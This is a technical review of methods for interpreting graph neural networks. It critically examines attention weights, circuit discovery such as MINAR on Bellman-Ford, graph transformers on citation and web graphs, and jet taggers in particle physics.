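In the COLORS task, the network counts the green nodes in a graph. If there are four, the correct attention is a quarter on each green node and zero on the others. In TRIANGLES, the network counts triangles, and a node's correct attention is proportional to the number of triangles that contain it. The table gives the AUROC for ranking nodes that should get attention above those that should get none. Each range covers several network designs.

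| Source of the node scores | COLORS | TRIANGLES |
|---|---|---|
| Attention learned from the task alone | 0.67–0.79 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Attention trained to match the correct weights | 0.998–0.999 | 0.76–0.97 |
| Attention trained to match node-removal scores | 0.999 | 0.88 |
| Node removal in networks without attention | 0.992–0.998 | 0.77–0.79 |

Attention learned from the task alone was often wrong even about which nodes were green. The results also varied widely between runs, mainly because of the random starting values. In COLORS, the attention mechanism is a vector of three numbers, one for each colour, and its ideal direction is (0, 1, 0). Knyazev and colleagues ran 100 random starts and found that success depended on how close the starting vector was to that direction. They never saw a network recover from a poor start, even with longer training.

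They counted a start as good if its cosine similarity to the ideal was above 0.5. A random direction meets this condition about one time in four with three colours, but only about one time in fifty with 16 colours. Poor starts persist because the attention weight also multiplies the training signal. A green node that receives little attention barely changes the network's parameters, so the network has little chance to learn that green matters.

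A model could give correct answers even when its attention was inaccurate. One design got every count right on graphs like those in training, although its attention's average AUROC over all the test graphs was only 0.79. On larger graphs its accuracy fell to 11%. Accuracy over the combined test graphs came close to 100% only when attention was almost perfect, and was noticeably lower even at an AUROC of 0.99.

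Supervision fixed most of this on COLORS. But when attention is trained to pick out the correct nodes, its success in doing so isn't evidence that attention trained without supervision reveals what a network uses. Knyazev and colleagues also tried a form of supervision that doesn't need the correct nodes to be marked. They trained a network without attention, removed each node in turn, and recorded how much the output changed. They then trained a second network to match its attention to these changes.

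The removal scores themselves identified the green nodes almost perfectly in networks without attention weights. COLORS suits this method because removing a green node should lower a correct count by one, while removing any other node should leave it unchanged. On TRIANGLES, removal did only slightly better than the best learned attention. But the networks without attention gave the right count for only 46% to 66% of the triangle graphs similar in size to the training graphs, so there was less reason to expect their scores to match the correct solution.

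### A circuit for shortest paths

A textbook algorithm allows a more detailed check because each of its steps is known. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node. In each step, every node updates its distance $d_v$ with

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u}\,(d_u + w_{uv})$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge from $u$ to $v$, and $u$ can be $v$ itself at a length of zero. Suppose the source is 2 from node a and 7 from node b, and a is 3 from b. After one step, the distances to a and b are 2 and 7. After two steps, b's distance falls to 5, because the route through a is shorter.

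In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a two-round GNN to carry out two of these steps. The first author also led the edge-gradient analysis. The GNN takes the minimum of the incoming messages instead of their sum. The training graphs had at most six nodes, while the test graphs had up to 200. A penalty on the sum of the parameters' absolute values pushed unnecessary parameters towards zero.

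MINAR searches for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out a particular computation. The circuit's nodes are neurons, units that each hold one number at a time. Its edges are the learned parameters that connect neurons, not edges of the input graph. The network uses the same parameters at every input node, so a single circuit runs at all 200 nodes of a large test graph. The circuit shows what the network does with a message, but not which input edges were on the shortest path.

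The direct way to score a connection is to remove it and measure how the output changes. That takes a separate run for each of the network's 18,240 connections, so MINAR estimates the change from gradients. It compares each graph $G$ with a corrupted copy $G'$ in which all lengths are zero and the starting values of the source and the other nodes are swapped. The score for the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

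$$s_{ij} = \left|\,\operatorname{mean}\left[(z'_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j}\right]\right|$$

Here $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the values of neuron $i$ on the original and corrupted graphs, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs. The derivative measures how that difference changes with neuron $j$. The mean is over all nodes and graphs, so positive and negative scores at different nodes can cancel. A slower version averages the gradient over 20 steps between the two inputs.

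MINAR then takes the highest-scoring connection, finds the input-to-output path through it with the largest total score, and adds that path to the circuit. It repeats this until it has added a chosen number of paths. Because every path is complete, the circuit can run as a network by itself.

In the Bellman–Ford network, MINAR found a circuit of ten connections. On its own, the circuit had a relative-error score of 0.0545 on the test graphs, slightly better than the full network's 0.0578. When He and colleagues removed only the circuit, the error rose to about 21,871. Networks trained from four other random initializations used different neurons to do the same computation.

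The size of the circuit was known in advance. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, had studied the same design with a loss that adds a penalty for every nonzero parameter. They proved that a network close enough to the minimum of this loss on a few small graphs must carry out Bellman–Ford on graphs of any size. The smallest number of nonzero parameters that can do this is

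$$mL + mK + K$$

for $K$ steps of the algorithm and $L$ rounds, where each message or update function has $m$ layers. All three numbers are 2 here, which gives 10. The proof does not guarantee the outcome of a particular training run, because in practice the penalty is on the size of the parameters instead of their number. But it makes the match much more convincing than agreement with a set of marked edges.

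He and colleagues also trained a version on graphs without self-loops. The minimum over incoming messages then leaves out a node's own distance, so the update function has to make that comparison itself. MINAR found a circuit of 17 connections, and its parameters showed how the network did this:

$$\min(p, q) = p - \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q)$$

where $p$ is the best distance through a neighbour and $q$ is the node's own. If $p$ is 7 and $q$ is 5, the formula subtracts 2 from 7. If $p$ is already the smaller, it subtracts nothing.

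### A different solution from the textbook's

In the same setup, one network clearly did not use the expected algorithm. He et al. trained it to predict both the shortest distance and whether the source can reach each node within two steps. The standard algorithm for the second task is breadth-first search, which marks the source's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. The input included a separate marker on the source for this search.

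The network was 100% accurate on reachability, but the circuit contained no separate search. Its 11 connections were almost the same as the Bellman–Ford circuit, and the reachability output was

$$-0.2927\,h + 2.6463$$

where $h$ is the network's internal value for the shortest distance. Nodes that the source has not reached keep a very large distance, so a simple cut-off on distance separates them from the rest. The rule would fail for a reachable node whose distance was long enough to exceed the cut-off, but the test graphs did not expose this weakness.

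Edge scores on the input graph would probably have missed the shortcut, because Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search spread information across a graph in the same way. The scores could have matched the expected edges closely and still led readers to infer the wrong algorithm.

### Seven algorithms in one network

He and colleagues then applied MINAR to a network with 99,712 connections between neurons, trained on seven graph algorithms at once. The network had not learned every task well. On test graphs larger than those in training, its accuracy ranged from 36% for depth-first search to 98% for breadth-first search.

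For most of the tasks, selecting parameters by gradient-based scores gave better circuits than taking the largest parameters. The simplest of these scores, the gradient of the output difference with respect to each parameter, often beat MINAR's main method. Related algorithms also shared parts of their circuits. The circuits for the three algorithms that use edge lengths overlapped strongly, as did those for depth-first search and two tasks whose standard solutions depend on it.

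These overlaps are weaker evidence of recovery than the ten-connection circuit. We would expect them if the network reused steps, but He and colleagues did not identify those steps in the circuits. For some tasks, the corrupted inputs also don't isolate the algorithm well. For example, whether removing a node would disconnect a graph depends only on the graph's structure, but the corruption for that task changes only the position numbers attached to the nodes.

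### Was it the reading method or the design?

In the Bellman–Ford network, ranking connections by the size of their parameters found the same ten connections as MINAR's gradient scores. The penalty had left so little else in the network that a simple method was enough to find them.

The opposite comparison, which applies the same method at different stages of training, also favours the design. The network already did well on large graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but its circuit had 73 connections. That number fell to 31 after 2,000 passes and 10 by 3,000. The circuits' errors were 0.0578, 0.0565 and 0.0545 respectively, so the extra training made the network much easier to read while barely changing how well it worked.

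The choice of method mattered more when the network had not been made sparse or had its messages limited. Gradient scores beat parameter size in most of the seven-algorithm tests, and GAtt did much better on Infection than averaging the same attention weights. But it was also less clear what those networks were computing. The reachability shortcut is the best evidence here that a circuit search can teach us something new, since the researchers had neither built it in nor predicted it. Even so, they could read it from a single line of parameters because training had removed almost everything else.

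## What have the pictures suggested about networks trained on real data?

Networks trained on citations, web pages or particle collisions can't be checked against a known solution like the ten-connection Bellman–Ford circuit. Researchers usually notice a pattern in a picture and suggest what the network might be doing. Some then test the suggestion by removing part of the network, but many don't.

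### Attention graphs on seven datasets

El and colleagues trained four designs to classify the nodes of seven graphs. One has fixed coefficients like a GCN's, and another lets each node attend only to its neighbours, as in GAT. The other two are a biased graph transformer, which adds the bonus for short distances described in the first section, and an unbiased one, which doesn't. Every network had one or two rounds, and those with learned attention had one or two heads.

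The seven graphs are the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, the university web page graphs Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, and Chameleon and Squirrel, whose nodes are Wikipedia articles joined by hyperlinks. The university pages are classified by kind of page, and the Wikipedia articles by level of monthly traffic. An edge joins two nodes of the same class 81% of the time on Cora and 74% on Citeseer, but only 11% to 24% on the other five graphs.

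For each transformer, they thresholded the attention product to keep about as many edges as the input graph has, then compared the result with the input using the F1 score. F1 combines the share of kept edges that are in the input with the share of input edges that were kept. If both graphs have the same number of edges, F1 is the share of edges they have in common. The biased transformers scored between 28% and 86%, and the unbiased ones scored under 4%.

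El and colleagues conclude that attention in the unbiased transformers doesn't reflect the input graph. The figures support this, but the result is hardly surprising because, according to the published formulas, this design receives the words at each node but no information about the edges. It could only have reproduced the citations by predicting them from the text.

The high scores of the biased transformers are also partly built in, because the bonus encodes which nodes are close. An untrained network with the same bonus would be a useful comparison. But the bonus alone doesn't fully explain the scores. If all raw scores were equal, a distant node would get about 0.37 times the weight of a neighbour, whereas the trained networks gave non-neighbours at most 3% of the average weight of neighbours. However, El and colleagues count a node's attention to itself as attention to its neighbourhood,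 so heavy self-attention could account for much of that gap.

The overlap fell when the biased transformers had two rounds instead of one. On Squirrel with one head, it fell from 84% to 49%. El and colleagues take this as a sign of more complex information flow. But the attention product gives weight to nodes two steps away, so the overlap would fall even if both rounds followed the input edges exactly.

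### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose the input graph has $m$ edges and $n$ nodes, and someone draws $m$ edges at random from the $n^2$ ordered pairs. Each drawn edge has a probability of $m/n^2$ of being in the input, so

$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \frac{m}{n^2}$$

On Cora this baseline is 10,556 / 2,708², or 0.14%, which is about 15 shared edges. The unbiased transformers scored 0.13% to 0.38% there, or 14 to 40 shared edges. El and colleagues don't give the baseline, but it follows from their counts of nodes and edges.

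| Dataset | Chance F1 (%) | Unbiased transformers (%) | Biased transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.14 | 0.13–0.38 | 37–62 |
| Citeseer | 0.08 | 0.13–0.69 | 28–42 |
| Chameleon | 0.70 | 0.39–1.24 | 28–59 |
| Squirrel | 0.80 | 0.07–0.51 | 49–86 |
| Cornell | 0.89 | 0.21–1.25 | 44–61 |
| Texas | 0.97 | 0.61–3.69 | 45–58 |
| Wisconsin | 0.82 | 0.95–1.48 | 41–59 |

Most of the unbiased scores are too close to chance to read much into the difference. The threshold adds some uncertainty, because El and colleagues searched for it in steps of 0.001, while an equal share of attention on Cora is only 0.0004. If attention was nearly even, the search may have missed the intended number of edges. A random drawing with the wrong number of edges has an expected F1 anywhere from near zero to about twice the chance level in the table. That might explain the very low scores on Squirrel, or attention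 there may have gone to articles with few links.

A few scores, such as 3.69% on Texas, are too high for this explanation. But the Texas score comes from only 12 shared edges out of 325, in a graph of 183 pages. If every page attended to a single page that happened to have 12 links, the drawing would match those 12 edges even though the attention wasn't following links.

The unbiased transformers' strongest attention on Cora probably didn't single out papers on the same topic either. About a sixth of all pairs of papers in Cora share a topic, while 81% of the citations do, so arrows drawn at random between papers on the same topic would have an expected F1 of about 0.7%. All four networks scored well below that.

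### Diagonals and vertical lines

The thresholded heatmaps of the biased transformers have a strong diagonal, especially with two rounds, so nodes attend heavily to themselves. El and colleagues suggest that these networks may classify a node mainly by its own features. The design could also have produced the diagonal. The bonus is one divided by the distance between two nodes, so it is undefined for self-attention, where the distance is zero. If the program used a large value there, the diagonal would appear without any training.

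The heatmaps of the unbiased transformers have vertical lines instead, because nearly all nodes attend to the same few senders. El and colleagues call these senders reference nodes and hypothesise that the network classifies a node by comparing it with them. In support, they mention that graph transformers benefit from extra nodes that exchange messages with every other node.

The evidence for the hypothesis is the pattern in the heatmaps, because El and colleagues didn't intervene on any reference node. Replacing a reference node's words with those of a node from another class would be one way to test it. If the network compares other nodes with the reference node, many predictions should change. If few change, the node may be an attention sink, which receives a lot of attention but contributes little.

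The vertical lines were clearer with two rounds than with one, but matrix multiplication can produce this effect. Suppose three nodes have these weights in round 1:

| Receiver | From x | From y | From z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| y | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| z | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Each node gives the most attention to a different sender in round 1. If every node spreads its attention evenly in round 2, the attention product averages the three round-1 rows, and all three nodes get 0.3 from x, 0.4 from y and 0.3 from z. A threshold of 0.35 then leaves one complete vertical line at y. Since the lines also appeared in one-round networks, multiplication can't have created all of them, but it may explain why they became clearer.

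### Similar accuracy, different algorithms?

El and colleagues' broadest claim is that biased and unbiased transformers reach similar accuracy with different algorithms. But the accuracies are close only on the three sets of university pages. On Wisconsin, for example, the biased transformers averaged 76% to 80% and the unbiased ones 80% to 81%. On Cora, the biased transformers reached 84% to 87%, while the unbiased ones reached 69%.

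Even on the university pages, the two networks might use the same algorithm despite their different heatmaps. If a page's own words are enough to classify it, both networks could rely on the residual connections, which the heatmaps leave out, and largely ignore the other pages. Neither attention pattern would then have much effect on the classification.

The accuracy figures fit this reading. The unbiased transformers scored 69% on Cora in all four configurations, so an extra round or head made no difference. El and colleagues didn't report a direct test, which would be to set every message to zero, keep the residual connection, and measure the accuracy again.

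### Long edges in particle jets

Unlike work on citation networks, particle physics has a theory of what a neural network should detect. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets. When a top quark decays into three lighter quarks, its jet tends to have three dense clusters, called prongs. A jet from a light quark or a gluon, called a QCD jet after the theory of the strong force, usually has one. A jet tagger is a network that predicts what kind of particle started a jet.

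*Do graph neural networks learn traditional jet substructure?* (Mokhtar, Kansal and Duarte, 2022) is an early attempt to interpret the edges of a tagger, in this case ParticleNet, a GNN with three rounds and no attention weights. ParticleNet links each particle to its nearest neighbours and rebuilds these links in every round. Round 1 finds neighbours by the particles' positions in the jet, while later rounds use their states, so an edge in round 3 can join particles that are far apart in the jet.

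Mokhtar and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to score every edge in every round for 10,000 jets, and repeated this with ten untrained networks. In the last round of the trained network, the five most relevant edges spanned larger angles in top jets than in QCD jets. The most relevant edges were also more likely to connect different clusters in top jets. The untrained networks showed almost no difference between the two kinds of jet.

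They infer that ParticleNet uses familiar properties of a jet, such as its number of prongs. The comparison with untrained networks shows that the pattern comes from training. But they didn't delete the long edges in the main experiments, so we don't know how much the predictions depended on those edges. Training also changed which edges existed in round 3, so the most relevant edges may be longer partly because more long edges were available.

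The result also depends on how the clusters are defined. Mokhtar and colleagues used an algorithm that divides every jet into exactly three clusters, including QCD jets with a single prong, and they list this choice as a limitation.

### A term that looked too small to matter

The Particle Transformer lets every particle in a jet attend to every other. Before the softmax, it adds an interaction term to each raw attention score, computed from physical quantities such as the angle between the two particles. *Interpreting Transformers for Jet Tagging* (2024) found that the model's attention weights are almost binary, with each particle generally attending to at most one other. Drawings of these weights showed links both within and between clusters.

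*Why is Attention Sparse in Particle Transformer?* (Legge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of this pattern by comparing the two parts of the raw score, the ordinary attention score and the interaction term. In networks trained on JetClass, a dataset with ten types of jet, the ordinary attention score was almost always larger than the interaction term, often by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Pictures of the last round's attention drawn without the interaction term showed the same structures as before, including strong attention to the electron or muon that some top quarks produce. Both results suggested that the network could work without the interaction term.

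The ablation contradicted this. When Legge and colleagues set the interaction term to zero in the trained network, its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 40.5%. The network had come to depend on the term even though the task hardly requires it. A network trained without the term from the start had reached 84.9%.

Comparing the sizes was misleading because the weights depend only on differences between scores. Suppose two particles have ordinary scores of 10,001 and 10,000, which give the first a weight of 0.73. If the interaction term adds 2 to the second score, the second particle gets 0.73 instead, even though 2 is tiny compared with 10,000.

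Legge and colleagues found that the interaction term changed which particle had the highest score in only 3.6% of cases, counting each particle's attention in each head as one case. But each particle passes through many heads and rounds, and 85.4% of particles had at least one such change. A drawing of the last round can therefore look right even though it leaves out something the network depends on.

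### Six heads out of sixteen

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further by setting the outputs of individual heads to zero. They used a small Particle Transformer, with four heads in each of four rounds, trained to separate top jets from QCD jets. Six heads were enough to recover 97.3% of the full network's AUROC on this task.

This is less selective than it sounds, because random guessing would recover about half the AUROC of a nearly perfect network. The six heads are a good choice, ranking at the 96th percentile of randomly chosen sets of six. But there are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from sixteen, so if the random sample was typical, around 300 other sets would do at least as well.

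To see how the heads work together, Rai and Ganguly copied a head's output from a run on a clean jet into a run on a corrupted one, in which they had replaced particles with particles from other jets. They measured the direct effect as

$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where LD is the log of the predicted probability of a top jet minus the log of the predicted probability of a QCD jet. A value of 1 means that the copied output fully restores the clean result.

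A negative direct effect can mean that the copied output made the network more confident of a top quark, because the corrupted top jets looked slightly more like top jets to the network than the clean ones did. For example, if LD is 4.0 for the clean jet, 4.5 for the corrupted jet and 5.0 after copying, the direct effect is −1 even though copying raised LD.

They also copied one head's output and measured how much a later head's output changed. From these results, they describe an early head as the main source of information, several middle heads as relays, and a late head as the readout. The relays attend to pairs of particles that reflect the jet's prongs. These interventions are better evidence for the order of the heads than any drawing. But they act on whole heads, so they don't show which edges within a head mattered. A change in a later head's output also may not change the prediction.

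Rai and Ganguly's results complicate the earlier reading of ParticleNet. They trained simple linear models to predict known physical quantities from the internal states of the network they studied. Quantities that describe two prongs were easier to recover than those that describe three. They suggest that the network mainly detects the W boson, which the top quark produces when it decays and which then decays into two quarks. Relevant edges between clusters, like those in ParticleNet, would be as consistent with detecting two prongs as with detecting three. The two networks differ, so this doesn't refute Mokhtar and colleagues, but it shows that one can infer little about the computation from the length of an edge.

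### Deleting the highlighted splittings

In *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging*, Patel and Ganguly (2026) provide the clearest test of highlighted edges in jets. They represent a jet as a tree of splittings. Each node is a point where one branch of the jet divides into two, and each edge joins a splitting to a later one. A splitting is hard if the two branches separate with a large relative momentum, and soft if they don't. Theory predicts that the hard splittings will reveal a top quark or a Higgs boson.

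Patel and Ganguly applied GNNExplainer, GNNShap and GradCAM to three taggers, including ParticleNet and the Particle Transformer. GNNShap gives each edge a Shapley value, and GradCAM uses gradients to score nodes. The scores cover all rounds together, so they can't show in which round an edge mattered.

For Higgs and top jets in the Particle Transformer, GNNShap put most of its weight on the hard splittings, as theory predicts. GNNExplainer and GradCAM also gave considerable weight to soft splittings. Patel and Ganguly suggest that both explanations are valid, and that GNNShap identifies the decisive evidence while the other two methods also show the context the network uses to confirm it.

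They then measured two changes in the predicted probability $f$ of the correct class:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+} = f(G) - f(G \setminus G_{\text{expl}}), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-} = f(G) - f(G_{\text{expl}})$$

The first formula removes the highlighted edges $G_{\text{expl}}$ from the graph $G$, and the second keeps only those edges. Removing the edges GNNShap highlighted lowered the probability by nearly 1 for most Higgs and top jets, while keeping only those edges hardly changed it. This supports the claim that the network relies on the highlighted splittings. Neither formula includes a comparison with randomly chosen edges, which would make the evidence stronger.

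Removing the edges that GNNExplainer and GradCAM ranked highest also lowered the probability sharply, so the test doesn't settle whether these two methods are right about the soft splittings.

For QCD jets, removing the edges GNNShap selected changed almost nothing. Patel and Ganguly argue that the evidence for a QCD jet is spread over the whole tree, so no small group of edges is decisive. Another explanation is that the network predicts QCD when it finds no hard splittings. Removing edges can't create hard splittings, so the prediction would stay the same whichever edges are removed.

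They also compared the explanations with standard physical measures. For each jet, they averaged a property of its splittings, weighted by the explanation scores, and correlated this average with a measure of how clearly the jet has two prongs. For Higgs jets in the Particle Transformer, the correlation reached 0.65 when the property was the momentum of the splittings. But an unweighted average would probably also correlate with this measure, because both depend on the jet's structure, so only the improvement over the unweighted average would be evidence about the network.

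*KIGNet* (2025) reports a coarser result. Its tagger builds four graphs of each jet, each with edge weights from a different physical quantity. GradCAM assigned about 76% of the total attribution to the two graphs based on angle and transverse momentum, compared with 50% under an equal division. This fits what theory predicts about radiation in jets, but it ranks kinds of edge weight and doesn't identify particular edges or rounds.

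### Testing a physical quantity without highlighting edges

An intervention can also change the jet itself rather than the edges. In *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks*, Budhraja, Singh and Singh (2026) trained ParticleNet to distinguish jets started by quarks from those started by gluons. Gluon jets tend to be broader and have more particles. The number of particles alone gives an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84, depending on the jet's momentum, while ParticleNet reached 0.84 to 0.90. They then investigated what ParticleNet had learned besides particle count.

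Budhraja and colleagues moved all the particles in a jet about 5% closer to or further from its axis, leaving their number, momenta and types unchanged. The network scored most jets as more gluon-like when they were broader. The effect was strongest for jets with about 18 to 27 particles, of which 80% to 90% shifted in this direction. It fell almost to zero for gluon jets with many particles, probably because the particle count was already enough to classify them.

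This is direct evidence that the network responds to a jet's width, which no drawing of relevant edges could provide, but it doesn't show which edges carry that information. Uniform scaling keeps each particle's nearest neighbours the same in round 1. In later rounds, the network chooses new neighbours from the particles' states, so the edges themselves may change.

### Attention over the rounds themselves

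HISTOGRAPH, which Galron, Sinai and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning from Historical Activations in Graph Neural Networks*, puts attention weights on the rounds instead of the edges. Instead of classifying a graph from its nodes' final states alone, it takes a weighted sum of their states from every round. It compares each node's final state with that node's state in every round, averages the resulting scores over the nodes, and divides by their total:

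$$\alpha_l = \frac{c_l}{\sum_{l'} c_{l'}}$$

where $c_l$ is the average score for round $l$. Without a softmax, weights can be negative. Scores of 3, −1 and 2 give weights of 0.75, −0.25 and 0.5, so the network can subtract one round's states from another's.

Galron and colleagues plotted these weights for a 64-layer network trained on IMDB-B, a set of small social networks. The largest weights were on layers 0 (the input) to 5 and on the final layer. They interpret this as a balance between local information from the early rounds and global information from the last one. Early states may be useful because of over-smoothing, in which the states of different nodes become increasingly alike as rounds pass.

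A simpler possible explanation for the weight on the final round is that the final state supplies the query, so its high score may partly reflect its similarity to itself. Galron and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards recent rounds. The "global" label is also doubtful, because these graphs have about 20 nodes on average and a message has probably crossed the whole graph long before round 64.

They tested the learned weights by replacing them with random attention or a plain average. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

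| Dataset | Plain average | Random attention | HISTOGRAPH |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-M | 54.7 | 54.7 | 61.9 |
| IMDB-B | 75.5 | 76.6 | 87.2 |
| PROTEINS | 70.1 | 80.1 | 97.8 |
| PTC | 73.2 | 73.6 | 79.1 |

Learned weights clearly did better, so their values matter. But the HISTOGRAPH scores in this comparison match those reported for five-layer networks, whereas the plot of early and final rounds comes from a 64-layer network. A five-layer network has no long middle stretch, so the ablation can't test whether the deeper network ignores its middle rounds. With 64 layers on IMDB-B, HISTOGRAPH trained from scratch reached 72% and a network that averaged the final states reached 71%, so the weights in the plot made little difference to the score.

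Results on Cora better support the value of early rounds. A 64-layer GCN classified only 28.7% of papers correctly, and adding HISTOGRAPH raised this to 77.5%. Access to earlier states evidently helps when the final ones have become too similar. To test the pattern in the plot, one could compare the accuracy of two versions of the 64-layer network, one keeping only layers 0 to 5 and the final layer, and the other keeping seven layers from the middle.

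## Does a large attention weight mean that the edge mattered?

Drawing large attention weights as thick lines is useful only if those lines mark messages that affected the prediction. An edge mattered to a prediction if removing its message would have noticeably changed the prediction. The attention weight is one factor in that message, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how much anyone can infer from it.

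### The dispute in language processing

Jain and Wallace started the debate with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), a paper on text classifiers. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), describes that paper's two main experiments. The first compared attention weights with other measures of each word's importance. The weights did not consistently correlate with gradients, according to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023). Jain and Wallace then searched for and found different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that attention doesn't explain a network's answer if the network can attend to other words and give the same answer.

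Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the search set each weight freely, whereas a real network must compute its weights for every input with the same parameters. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they also found that the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. A prediction can also have more than one good explanation, so finding alternative weights does not rule out the learned ones.

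Serrano and Smith removed words and recorded how soon the classifier's decision changed. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gave a better ranking of the words than the weight alone, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021).

The search for alternative weights would probably succeed easily on many graphs. Suppose papers B and C send paper A identical messages. Any division of attention between them gives A the same state, so moving all of B's weight to C changes nothing. On Cora, where 81% of citations join papers on the same topic, many neighbours may be nearly interchangeable. But A still depends on receiving the message from one of them, so the experiment would show that B and C can replace each other, not that the network ignored both.

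### A large weight on a small message

A node receives each message vector multiplied by its attention weight. A weight of 0.8 on a message of length 0.1 delivers 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a message of length 3 delivers 0.6, so the edge with the smaller weight delivers over seven times as much. *Order in the Court* (2021) notes that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed taking message length into account for language models.

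In a graph transformer, each node computes a key, which affects how much attention it receives, and a separate value vector, which it sends. A node can therefore receive a lot of attention even if its value vector is close to zero.

Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, measured a case where a large attention weight carried only a small message. The network was GraphGPS, which combines message passing with a graph transformer's attention. The input was a molecule plus a virtual node, an extra node connected to every atom and with no chemical content. In the 10% of molecules where the virtual node received the most attention, its value vector was about a tenth as long as the average. At that length, a weight of 0.5 contributes about as much as a weight of 0.05 on a value vector of average length, which is close to the 0.04 each node would get if attention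 were split equally among 24 nodes.

GAT leaves less room for this mismatch, because it computes the score and the message from the same vector. In the notation of the first section, node $u$ sends $W h_u$, and the score of its edge to $v$ is

$$e_{uv} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1^{\top} W h_v + a_2^{\top} W h_u\big)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two halves of the learned vector $a$. If $W h_u$ is close to zero, the sender's term $a_2^{\top} W h_u$ is close to zero too. Such a message can get the largest weight only if the other senders' terms are negative or also close to zero.

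### One ranking for every receiver

In the same formula, the receiver's term, $a_1^{\top} W h_v$, is the same for every edge entering $v$, so only the sender's term can give one neighbour a higher score than another. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve the order of the scores. Brody and colleagues conclude that each GAT head ranks all the nodes of the graph in a single order, and that every receiver ranks its own neighbours in that order.

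The receiver can change only how much the senders' weights differ. Suppose three senders have terms of 2, 1 and 0. For a receiver with a term of 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For a receiver with a term of −3, the sums are −1, −2 and −3, which LeakyReLU shrinks to −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. The weights are then 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, which are closer together but in the same order.

Suppose a biology paper and a physics paper both receive messages from the same two papers, one on each subject. A single GAT head cannot make each receiver favour the sender on its own subject, because if it ranks the biology sender higher for one receiver, it does so for both. A thick line from the biology sender to the physics receiver would therefore mean that the biology sender ranks highly in general, not that the two have a special relationship.

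Brody and colleagues built a task, DictionaryLookup, in which different receivers must rank the senders differently. Half of the nodes hold a letter and a number, and the other half hold only a letter. Each node in the second half has to find the number that goes with its letter. A GAT with one head could not learn even the training examples. In one graph with ten nodes in each half, all ten receivers gave most of their attention to the same sender. With eight heads, each with its own ranking, GAT learned the training examples but did poorly on new ones. GATv2 solved the task with one head, even with 100 letters.

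Some datasets may not need a different ranking of neighbours for each node. Brody and colleagues report that Veličković, GAT's first author, agreed that GAT suited the datasets of its time, such as Cora, where some nodes might have been important to all their neighbours.

GAT's fixed ranking limits what we can infer from a large attention weight, but the message on that edge may still have had a large effect. GAtt predicted the effect of changing an edge much better in GAT than in GATv2, although GATv2 has the more flexible attention.

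### Nearly equal weights

Attention can also fail to distinguish edges because the node states contain too little information. Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Graph Attention Retrospective* for random graphs with two classes of nodes. Each node's features are random numbers centred on $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$. An edge joins two nodes of the same class with probability $p$ and of different classes with probability $q$. If $p$ is larger than $q$, good attention should favour edges within a class.

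When $\mu$ is much larger than $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, a suitable attention mechanism can divide nearly all of a node's attention equally among neighbours of its own class. GAT's scoring rule cannot do this, because its fixed ranking makes a single head favour the same class for every receiver. Fountoulakis and colleagues therefore constructed a mechanism with an extra layer. They also proved that a simple classifier can sort the nodes by their features alone in this case, so attention separates the edges most clearly when the graph isn't needed.

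A simplified rule from *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (2024) illustrates how the separation fades. With one feature per node, the rule gives an edge a high score if the two features have the same sign and a low score if they don't. Two nodes of the same class get a high score with probability

$$\Phi(\mu/\sigma)^2 + \big(1-\Phi(\mu/\sigma)\big)^2$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For $\mu = 3\sigma$ this is 99.7%, for $\mu = \sigma$ it is 73%, and for $\mu = \sigma/4$ it is 52%, barely better than a coin toss. The weights in this example would still be unequal, but many of the thick lines would be on the wrong edges.

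Fountoulakis and colleagues proved that if $\mu = \kappa\sigma$, any attention mechanism misjudges at least a fraction $2(1-\Phi(\kappa))^2$ of the edges between classes, with a probability that approaches 1 as the graph grows. That is 5% for $\kappa = 1$ and 19% for $\kappa = 0.5$. The bound rules out only perfect separation of the two kinds of edge, although they describe it as a failure to distinguish them.

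Fountoulakis and colleagues' result for GAT's own scoring rule is more relevant to drawings of attention weights. If $\mu$ is at most a fixed multiple of $\sigma$ and the parameters stay bounded, then for almost every node, at least 90% of the neighbours in each class get a weight within a constant factor of an equal share. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so for a node with ten neighbours, weights between 0.03 and 0.3 could satisfy it and would look far from uniform in a drawing. In simulations with 1,000 nodes, the weights clustered around the equal share, though the researchers set the parameters by formula instead of training the networks.

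When attention weights are nearly equal, a plot of them mostly shows how many neighbours each node has. The edges may still matter together, because a network that averages fifty noisy neighbours can get a clear signal even if no single edge has much effect. In that case the equal weights describe the computation correctly, but they don't help a reader choose which edges to look at.

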